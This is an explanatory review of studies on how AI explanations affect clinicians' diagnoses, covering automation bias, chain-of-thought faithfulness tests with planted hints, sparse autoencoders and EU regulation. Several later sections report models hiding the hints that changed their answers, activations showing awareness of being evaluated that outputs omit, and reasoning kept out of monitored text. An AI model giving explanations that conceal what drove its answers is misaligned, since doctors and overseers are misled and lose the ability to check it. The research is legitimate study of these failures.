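Every participant saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw nothing more. The others also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, a set of similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. On their own, participants were right 69.7% of the time. The AI's help changed their accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

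| Shown with the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm, compared with showing only the AI's confidence, was statistically significant, but the four formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

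The overall gain from explanations depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those figures held for a less accurate AI, explanations would produce a net loss once its accuracy fell below about 58%.

The written explanations rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text cited the mole's mismatched halves. A dermatologist knows that harmless moles can be lopsided too, but a lay reader has no reason to doubt the argument. Lay people were also poor judges of the explanations' quality. When the AI was right, text had an especially clear advantage over heat maps, about 12 points, among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor.

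*Nature Medicine* published the final version of the paper in August 2026. Lead author Orson Xu gave the same main figures, a gain of about 13% and a loss of about 21%, in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. According to the article, doctors will increasingly have to talk patients out of wrong diagnoses that a chatbot has explained well.

The second experiment was much harder. The researchers showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of rashes and other skin conditions and asked them to enter their top three diagnoses. Without AI, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI's accuracy was about 79%. The physicians' accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the AI's prediction and confidence, but by 17.7 points when they also read a written explanation.

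*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article on the published paper, reports that clinicians did best with only the prediction. On average, they did 8.1 points worse with the written explanation, but the preprint's confidence interval for that difference runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that written explanations made physicians more accurate, and only weak evidence that they made physicians less accurate.

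Wrong AI advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. Columbia DBMI attributes this to expertise acting as a firewall, but the physicians were wrong so often to begin with that they had few correct answers for bad advice to change. A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is better evidence that expertise protects against bad advice. The students followed the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

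The physicians' caution also made them less accurate than the AI. A physician who copied every prediction would have been right almost four times in five, but the average physician's first choice with the AI's help was right only about a third of the time. Some evidently listed the AI's suggestion second or third, since about 60% of their answers included the correct diagnosis somewhere.

Written explanations did have one benefit for physicians, which was that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. That could be useful because a doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

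### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Written explanations did better in a test with specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s picture quiz. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw a different type of output from the language model GPT-4: a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a chain-of-thought explanation, in which the model writes out step-by-step reasoning with its answer.

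Radiologists with the chain-of-thought explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer. The short answer improved accuracy by 5.0 points over no AI and the list by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. The short answer often included a brief reason, so its comparison with the chain-of-thought explanation was between about 60 words of explanation and about 190.

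Part of the advantage may have come from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed some of its diagnoses, and it was right on 80% of the cases in that format, compared with 75% for the short answer. The difference is one case in 20, but it would account for 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage if every radiologist got that case right with the step-by-step format and wrong with the short answer.

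Spitzer and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they kept only the cases on which the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these with the chain-of-thought explanation and 89.6% with the short answer. That gap could be chance, though dropping cases also made a real effect harder to detect. Second, they kept all the cases and adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, and radiologists still did better with the chain-of-thought explanation. When they adjusted separately for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage was 7.0 points but no longer statistically significant.

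Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes, but their data support this only in comparison with the list. When the AI's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists with the list repeated it in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. They repeated it in 30% of cases with the chain-of-thought explanation and 25% to 31% with the short answer, so the extra reasoning made little difference.

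The radiologists do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely either. When the diagnosis was right but the chain-of-thought explanation contained errors, they still agreed with the diagnosis 94% of the time, slightly more often than when the explanation was correct. Some may have recognised that the diagnosis was right without relying on the explanation. They also had no way to know whether GPT-4 had reached its answer through the written steps.

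### Following the AI into mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. In theory, explanations should reduce it, because a doctor who sees that the AI relied on something irrelevant can reject its advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations improve clinicians' diagnoses, using an ordinary model and models they had deliberately biased. According to MDedge, 226 hospital clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each clinician judged nine written cases for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The ordinary model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4% over the clinicians' baseline. The biased models lowered it by 11.3%, and explanations did not prevent this drop.

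e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the University of Michigan, reports that the explanations made the fault visible by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density was no evidence of pneumonia, and then distrust a prediction that might still have looked reasonable. Hospital doctors who are not radiologists may find that difficult, particularly if nobody has taught them to read a heat map.

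A mammography experiment had the opposite result. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI system's ratings by one step on a scale of suspicion like the one radiologists normally use. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations first on their own, then with the AI, and then with the AI and Grad-CAM heat maps. When they saw an altered rating before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without a heat map and 17.8% with one.

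The study probably overstates how much heat maps help, because the radiologists always saw them on the third reading. At least a month passed between readings, but by then the radiologists had seen the images twice and may have learned to doubt an AI that was so often wrong.

The altered ratings also differ from real mistakes. If the heat maps came from the unaltered network, they reflected its original ratings rather than the altered ones on the screen, and a radiologist could have noticed the mismatch. When a network makes a real mistake, its heat map reflects the same faulty calculation. A fairer test would use the network's own errors and vary whether the heat maps came second or third.

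### Ignoring correct advice

Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting correct AI advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant reviewed every scan without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus marks on the scan. Rejecting correct advice reduced accuracy more than accepting wrong advice did. The marks made participants less likely to reject correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

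One reason is that correct advice was more common than wrong advice. In *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, Yesil (2026) describes what is evidently the published version of the experiment, from *The Lancet Digital Health*. Yesil reports that the AI was right on 80% of the scans, which makes 40 correct predictions and 10 wrong ones. A doctor who rejected 15% of the correct predictions and accepted 40% of the wrong ones would make six mistakes by rejecting good advice and four by accepting bad advice, even though she was much more likely to err on any one wrong prediction than on any one correct one.

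Yesil also reports that correct AI advice with marks multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.84 compared with no AI. A doctor who gets 80% of scans right alone would then get about 88% right. But most of that gain could come from the prediction rather than the marks, and the figure leaves out the scans on which the AI was wrong.

Studies that measured the effects of explanations and predictions separately have often found that explanations add less. When Nicolson and colleagues tested both with clinicians dating pregnancies from ultrasound images, predictions reduced the average error far more than explanations did. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) found a clearer benefit from explanations, which raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of AI support without them.

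### When more agreement helps

These experiments are easier to reconcile if explanations often make people agree with the AI more. Suppose a doctor who is right 70% of the time adopts the AI's answer in 40% of cases and keeps her own in the rest. With an explanation, she adopts the AI's answer in 70% of cases but is no better at telling good advice from bad.

| AI's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy without explanation | Doctor's accuracy with explanation | Change |
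|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 84% | +6 points |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 50% | 62% | 56% | −6 points |

In the top row, the doctor without an explanation scores 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 70% = 78%. The explanation changes her accuracy by the extra share of cases in which she adopts the AI's answer, multiplied by the difference between the AI's accuracy and her own. It therefore helps if the AI is more accurate than she is and harms if the AI is less accurate.

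The same explanation can therefore help a junior doctor and harm a specialist. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a junior who is right 60% of the time gains 6 percentage points of accuracy from the extra agreement, while a specialist who is right 90% of the time loses 3. This fits the chest X-ray experiment, in which the marks helped non-radiologist physicians more clearly than they did radiologists. It also fits the harm from Jabbour and colleagues' biased models, whose advice was worse than the clinicians' own judgement.

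A better explanation would make the doctor more selective about when she adopts the AI's answer. Suppose she and the AI are each right 70% of the time, and the explanation makes her adopt the AI's answer in 70% of the cases where it is right but still only 40% of those where it is wrong. Her accuracy then rises from 70% to 76%, although neither she nor the AI is more accurate alone than before. The mammography experiment is the best evidence that explanations can have this kind of effect, but its design leaves room for doubt.

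The sums assume that the doctor is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. In practice, the doctor and the AI may make mistakes on different cases. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, and worse when the symptoms were unusual or the image contained something unexpected. A doctor who knew this could rely on the AI for faint rashes and on her own judgment for unusual ones, even if their overall accuracy was the same.

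Expertise can't explain every difference between the experiments. The primary care physicians were far less accurate than the AI, so agreeing with it more often should have helped them a great deal. The written explanations may have given them reasons to object, leading them to reject some correct predictions along with the wrong ones. Or explanations may have added little to this particular task. When a doctor has to name a disease from hundreds of possibilities, the AI's most useful contribution may be a name she hadn't thought of, which the prediction alone provides.

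The format of a written explanation also matters. Spitzer and colleagues think a list of five diagnoses may look complete and so discourage radiologists from considering a sixth. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its explanations sound more confident. Explanations that also presented the evidence against the diagnosis might have misled fewer lay people, but testing this would require a separate experiment.

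### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Doctors who see the AI's advice before they make up their minds may anchor on a wrong answer, while those who see it afterwards may be too attached to their own answer.

Xu and colleagues had lay people and physicians make two decisions about each image, one with the AI's advice on the screen and one with it hidden, and randomly assigned each participant to an order. The order made no detectable difference to the accuracy of the second decision in either group.

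They did find more deference when the AI went first. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher. But they gave that label to anyone who was right only when the AI was right. That would include physicians who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the few images it got wrong, and the task was so difficult that there must have been some. The same problem weakens their finding that deferential people performed worse before they saw any advice, since people with little skill were more likely to be classed as deferential.

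In the mammography study, it made almost no difference whether radiologists saw the rating before or after making their own reading. Without heat maps, they followed a wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first, and changed a correct reading to match it in 33.9% when they saw it afterward.

Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Zewe describes a version in which the system then suggests other conditions to consider. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. Both would make sense if early advice has more influence, whether it helps or harms. A hospital might then want to show the advice early if its system is very accurate, and delay it if it suspects the system has serious weaknesses. Asking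 for the doctor's view first also takes time, which matters more for a sepsis alert than for a routine mammogram.

What people learn about the AI beforehand can also affect how much they follow it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), the researchers showed nine readers five cases that the AI had got right, to build their trust, and then told them to check the AI's marks before looking at the scans. This is a reasonable way to study automation bias, but clinicians who had recently seen the system fail might behave differently.

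### Clinicians who respond differently

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the length of a pregnancy from 65 ultrasound images. The participants worked first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation that compared parts of each image with training images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation. The model's own error was 9.4 days. Averages like these can hide large differences between people.

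The last improvement could be chance, but individual clinicians' responses changed a great deal. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some participants became less accurate. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, though with ten participants only a very strong pattern would have been visible.

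The participants seemed to know whether the explanations had helped them. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose errors had shrunk. This is more encouraging than the finding described earlier that ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood explanations. Hospitals could reasonably let clinicians switch explanations off, provided they also check the clinicians' results.

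The explanations did not increase trust. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale, a change that could be due to chance. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some participants trusted the model less because it compared images differently from the way they did. If so, losing trust may have been a sensible response to learning how the model worked, and a developer who judged the explanations only by trust would have rejected them for the wrong reason.

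### Why mixed results slow adoption

These mixed results probably discourage hospitals from using explanations, though researchers have not measured how much. A benefit for one group of clinicians may not carry over to another, so a hospital would need to run an experiment with its own staff to find out whether explanations help them.

Detecting a small benefit from explanations would take a large experiment. If an explanation raised accuracy from 80% to 83%, researchers would need about 2,600 assessments with the explanation and another 2,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each doctor contributed many assessments, since one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other, and fewer if the same doctors judged the same cases with and without the explanation. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, which was larger than most, had about 500 assessments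 per group. Many null results in this field are therefore compatible with a small but worthwhile benefit.

The results also go out of date. Both Spitzer and Xu tested versions of GPT-4, which newer models had overtaken by the time the papers appeared in journals in 2026. A newer model may mislead doctors less often because it makes fewer errors, but its explanations may also be more persuasive, which could make doctors more likely to accept the errors it does make.

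Developers have little reason to pay for such trials. A company can cheaply add a Grad-CAM heat map to its product and advertise the product as explainable, but a trial is expensive and might show that the heat map does nothing. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that regulators had already suggested explanations in their guidance as a way to reduce harm from biased AI, although nobody had established that they work.

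Disappointing explanations may also put clinicians off the AI itself. Nicolson and colleagues asked participants at the beginning and end of their study whether they would be comfortable using machine learning to date pregnancies in their own practice. Agreement fell from 4.3 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, even though the model's estimates had cut participants' average error by a third. The study can't show that the explanations caused this drop, because participants had also used the model's estimates without explanations between the two surveys.

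### Showing how often the AI has been right

Hospitals can also help doctors decide when to rely on an AI, even if they don't explain its predictions. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of telling 272 people how well an AI performs. Stating its overall accuracy, the most common approach, did not improve their decisions. Their decisions did improve when they were told how well it had done on similar earlier cases, especially when the AI was confident but wrong.

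Separate accuracy figures for different kinds of case are more useful to a doctor than one overall figure. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of ordinary chest X-rays but only 45% of those from portable machines, which make up a fifth of the total. Its overall accuracy is 85%. A doctor who is right 75% of the time on both kinds, and who knows only the overall figure, would reasonably follow the AI every time and be right on 85% of X-rays. If she knew the separate figures, she would follow it on ordinary X-rays, use her own judgement on portable ones, and be right on 91%.

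Participants in Gurney and colleagues' study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better. They may not have been clinicians, so hospitals should repeat the test with their own staff before relying on the result. Hospitals would also have to decide which past cases count as similar and find out how those patients fared. A busy hospital could collect enough cases of a common finding such as pneumonia in months, but for a rare cancer it might need to pool records with other hospitals, where the AI may perform differently.

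## Explanations written by language models, and attempts to read models' internals

Shapley values could not answer the Zurich doctor's question about whether mannitol would lower a patient's risk. A large language model will answer within seconds. It can explain what mannitol does, refer to the patient's last scan and respond to a follow-up question about the dose. It can also use a nurse's note such as "can't lift left arm", which the Zurich system had no place for. These explanations seem to provide most of what clinicians ask for.

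Many medical researchers treat a language model's written chain of thought as an explanation of the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chain-of-thought reasoning. In 21.7% of all the papers, and in 14 of the 35 medical ones, the main method or a safety argument relied on the written reasoning being an accurate account of that computation.

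### Why the written reasons may not be the real ones

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Reasoning written before the answer is therefore part of the input the model uses to compute the answer, whereas SHAP values play no part in computing the prediction they explain. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need the written steps to solve hard problems.

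On easier problems, the network's internal activity may determine the answer before the model writes its first reasoning step. The steps then justify the answer without having produced it, and a reader can't tell this from the text. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one.

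Barez and colleagues think the design of these networks is partly responsible. Many components work on a problem at once, often by several routes, but a paragraph can describe only one route at a time. They acknowledge that most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

Suppose the doctor treating the woman with the cough asks a language model for a diagnosis and mentions that she suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung. The model agrees, citing the fast heart rate and low oxygen level. If it would have answered "pneumonia" without the doctor's remark, its explanation leaves out the deciding factor, which was the remark itself. The doctor would mistake her own suspicion for a second opinion, just like the doctor whose antibiotic order set off the sepsis alert.

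### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, since nothing else changed. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on three models, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered between 86% and 92% correctly. The researchers then added a hint that named a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B".

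| Model | Chose the wrong answer in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

Claude's 51% includes questions on which it rejected the hint. Among the answers that matched the hint, the share that mentioned it could be anywhere from 39% to 64%. Although Claude was open about the hint, it chose the wrong answer more often than ChatGPT-5 did.

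Developers train these models to follow instructions, so a flat statement that B is correct influences them unusually strongly. A vaguer suggestion would probably change their answers less often. The omission of the hint from their explanations is more worrying, because real medical records are full of hints, such as the suspected diagnosis in a referral letter.

In older research, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 lost up to 36 percentage points of accuracy when the example questions always had the right answer in the same position, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test with the right answer always at B in the examples, and the three newer models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Newer models may have overcome this weakness, or the exam questions may have been too easy for position to matter.

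Afolabi and colleagues also made the models quote a phrase from the question in support of each reasoning step. They then blanked out one quoted phrase at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they interpret as a sign that the models did not base their answers on many of the stated reasons. This is weak evidence, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model may give the same answer even after losing a clue it had used.

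The paper also reports that deletions fixed wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. But ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to fix, and its overall accuracy fell by two percentage points.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A doctor's notes, for example, might omit a colleague's suggestion but accurately describe the examination that confirmed it. Barez and colleagues agree that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. The objection is weaker when the hint reverses the answer, as it did on 72% to 82% of the medical questions, because the reasoning then omits the deciding factor. The objection also rests on experiments with small models and general-knowledge questions.

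### Changing the patient

Other tests change the patient's record instead of adding a hint. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes adding one phrase to an emergency case, such as "Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", without changing the symptoms or vital signs. If the model then gives the patient a lower priority and its explanation mentions only the vital signs, the explanation is unfaithful.

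Researchers can also test the reasons a model does give. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this for software that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. Suppose the software rejects a patient because her platelet count is 80 and the trial requires 100. A language model changes the count in her chart to 120, altering as little else as possible. The researchers check the edit and run the software again. If it still rejects her, the platelet count was not the whole reason.

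*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. One language model assesses a patient and explains its assessment, and a second model uses both to predict how the first would assess a slightly different patient. The test cases include people at risk of diabetes and heart disease. The paper reports that the explanations improve these predictions, so they must contain some information about how the first model behaves. They could still omit a factor that matters for other patients.

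### Are newer models more open?

The models that Afolabi and colleagues tested date from 2025, and all three companies have since released newer ones. Rates from one model or test do not reliably predict those from another. According to Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in one study and 59% in another, while the less specialised DeepSeek-V3 did so 7% of the time in the second study.

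Training models to reason step by step may therefore make them more likely to mention the hints they use, but greater ability may make them less likely to. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring the model than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding is about medicine, but a model that can reason more without writing it down can also leave more out of its explanation to a doctor.

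### Checking the argument against the patient

A doctor can use a language model's written reasoning as an argument about the patient, even if it misreports how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model writes that a patient may have a pulmonary embolism because she has a swollen calf, has just taken a long flight and has low oxygen despite a clear chest X-ray. Her doctor can examine the calf, ask about the flight and look at the X-ray. If all of this is true, it is a good reason to order a scan.

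Barez and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it with textbook medicine. They accept that the justification can help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but warn that it can also lead to too much trust and hide systematic errors.

An explanation needs correct facts, and language models often get them wrong. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies that compared clinicians working with and without language models. The models improved the quality of documentation, but factual error rates were still about 26% to 36%. The search ended in June 2025, so newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues recommend interfaces that show uncertainty and support verification. Such an interface could start by linking a finding like "swollen calf"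 to the line in the notes where someone recorded it.

An argument can also mislead when every statement in it is true. If the woman already takes a blood thinner, a clot is less likely, and an explanation that leaves this out makes the case for a clot look stronger than it is. The doctor could ask the model for the best argument against its diagnosis, but she may still need to read the chart herself.

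Checking an explanation takes time. Wang and colleagues found no overall time saving from using a language model in the three studies that measured it. Checking also takes knowledge. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate models' answers to 30 questions patients had posted online. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others, while the lay people rated them all about equally. Even specialists may not check closely. The radiologists in the previous section usually accepted a correct diagnosis when the reasoning behind it contained errors.

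Some outputs can't be checked this way. If a model puts the risk of sepsis at 30% on the basis of many weak signals, no short argument will show that the figure should be 30% and not 15%. Checking one patient at a time also can't reveal a pattern across patients. A triage model might give every uninsured patient a slightly lower priority and support each decision with sound medical reasons, so each nurse would find nothing wrong. To detect the pattern, someone would have to compare similar patients with and without insurance, or find out what the model was actually using.

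### How a sparse autoencoder works

Barez and colleagues hold models to a higher standard than people, partly because researchers can inspect a model's internal numbers, although these numbers are hard to interpret.

At each layer, a network represents its input as a list of numbers called activations. BiomedParse, a model for medical images, turns each image into 1,536 activations. A single activation seldom has a clear meaning because it may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary.

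Suppose the activations for one image are (2, 1, 3), and the dictionary includes features A = (1, 0, 1) and B = (0, 1, 1). Twice A plus B gives (2, 1, 3), so the autoencoder can describe the image as "A at strength 2, B at strength 1, everything else zero". The third activation was hard to interpret because both features contributed to it.

In one common version, the calculation is:

z = top-k(Wx + b),  x̂ = Vz + c

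Here x is the list of activations, and z holds the strengths of the features. The top-k step keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The columns of V are the dictionary, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂, without any specification of which features to find.

The features come without names. Researchers collect the images that activate a feature most strongly and look for what they share. If they are all CT scans that show the liver, the researchers might label the feature "liver on CT". The label is a guess, and it could be wrong if, for instance, the images all came from the same scanner. A stronger test is steering, in which researchers turn the feature up or down inside the model and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

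### Features in medical models

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on activations from BiomedParse and a general-purpose image model, DINOv3, using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. The features the autoencoders learned captured the type of scan, the part of the body and the angle of view. With only ten features, BiomedParse could identify anatomy with an AUROC of about 0.80, compared with 0.91 for all 1,536 activations. Wesp and colleagues describe this as recovering 87.8% of performance, though the ten features kept only about 73% of the model's advantage over guessing.

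A medical language model, MedGemma, labelled the 100 most coherent features of each model. A separate copy of MedGemma then tried to pick the right label for the same images from five options, and succeeded for 70 of the BiomedParse features and 83 of the DINOv3 features, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The labels evidently contain some information about the images, but two copies of one model may make the same mistakes, and no radiologist checked the labels. The scans also showed only normal anatomy, so the study can't show whether the models have a feature for a tumour.

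Radiology researchers have also applied the method to systems that write reports. In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024), a language model labelled each feature from radiologists' reports on the X-rays that activated it most. The language model then turned the labels of the features active on a new X-ray into a report. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied automatic labelling to MAIRA-2, a language model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports, and then tested the features by steering.

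The most convincing validation is in pathology. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers linked features to cell counts, and pathologists interpreted features to audit and steer the Virchow2 model. The paper's own method compares features with the cell types identified from gene activity in the same piece of tissue. A feature scores well only if it tracks one cell type and not others. Because gene activity is measured independently, a match is much better evidence than a label that looks right to a reader. A high score still doesn't show that the model relies on the feature when it makes a diagnosis.

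The pathologists who worked on Virchow2 examined the model but did not use its features to treat patients. No trial seems to have tested whether seeing such features improves clinicians' decisions.

The features may not be unique either. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026), a paper on prostate cancer grading, cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. A hospital that trained its autoencoder twice might therefore get different lists of reasons from the same model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that people read too much into feature labels and that weak validation then lets them make strong claims. It adds that failing to find a feature doesn't prove the model lacks the concept, since the researchers may have looked in the wrong layer.

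### Turning internal activity into text

Medical teams have borrowed these methods from AI companies, some of which have lowered their ambitions. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to explain fully how networks work by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A full explanation has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is easier. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

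*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation method that uses two copies of a language model. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out important information should score badly. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated but its written output did not mention this. The researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods.

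In principle, the same technique could reveal that a medical model's diagnosis came from the doctor's own remark. But a language model also writes these descriptions, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the training does not explicitly reward faithful or understandable descriptions. A hospital would need to test the descriptions with planted hints too.

Some researchers are more optimistic about understanding networks directly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons in modern networks already have a clear meaning, and that an old image model with unusual faults misled researchers. If that is right, sparse autoencoders may be unnecessary. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and it would need to be tested separately on medical models.

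Hospitals can rarely use any of these tools on the best-known commercial models, because the companies don't give customers access to the activations. The tests that use planted hints and edited charts require only the model's inputs and outputs, so a hospital could run both before buying a system and again after every update.

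## What regulators require, and whether medicine needs explanations

No EU-wide or US federal law generally requires a company to explain a medical AI system's individual outputs, and hospitals that test explanations with planted hints and edited charts do so by choice. Developers have therefore had little legal reason to improve their explanations, which may have contributed to the lag. But requiring explanations that often mislead would be unwise, and regulators may have been right to wait.

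A law can require information about a system as a whole, such as how accurate it is and in which patients. It can also require an explanation of a single output, such as why a patient's sepsis score is 70. Most legal duties concern information about the system, although medical papers sometimes claim that the law already requires explanations of single outputs.

### Which medical systems the EU's AI Act covers

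The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Medical software usually falls into this class because it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess before sale. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* describes this rule.

Other systems are high-risk because they are on a list, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*. Its health entries cover systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for healthcare services, systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, and systems that sort emergency calls or triage emergency patients. Under European Commission guidance, a system that invites women for mammograms is on the list if it also checks whether they are eligible, but generally not if it only identifies people who need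 preventive care.

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a July 2026 law (Future of Life Institute online edition, 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list and to 2 August 2028 for medical devices. The Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

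Systems already on sale by those dates are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore have a reason not to update an old model, even if the update would make it more accurate.

The EU nearly exempted medical devices from most of these duties. In December 2025 the Commission proposed exempting them unless it later applied particular requirements, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to a similar plan in the European Parliament, warning that devices would keep the high-risk label without any meaningful obligations. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the plan failed and only machinery moved to the lighter regime.

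The duties on devices could still shrink. The industry association MedTech Europe now wants to settle the matter in the revision of the EU's device laws. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which duties to limit for products whose own safety laws give equal protection. It may limit the duties on transparency and human oversight, among others.

### What the wording requires

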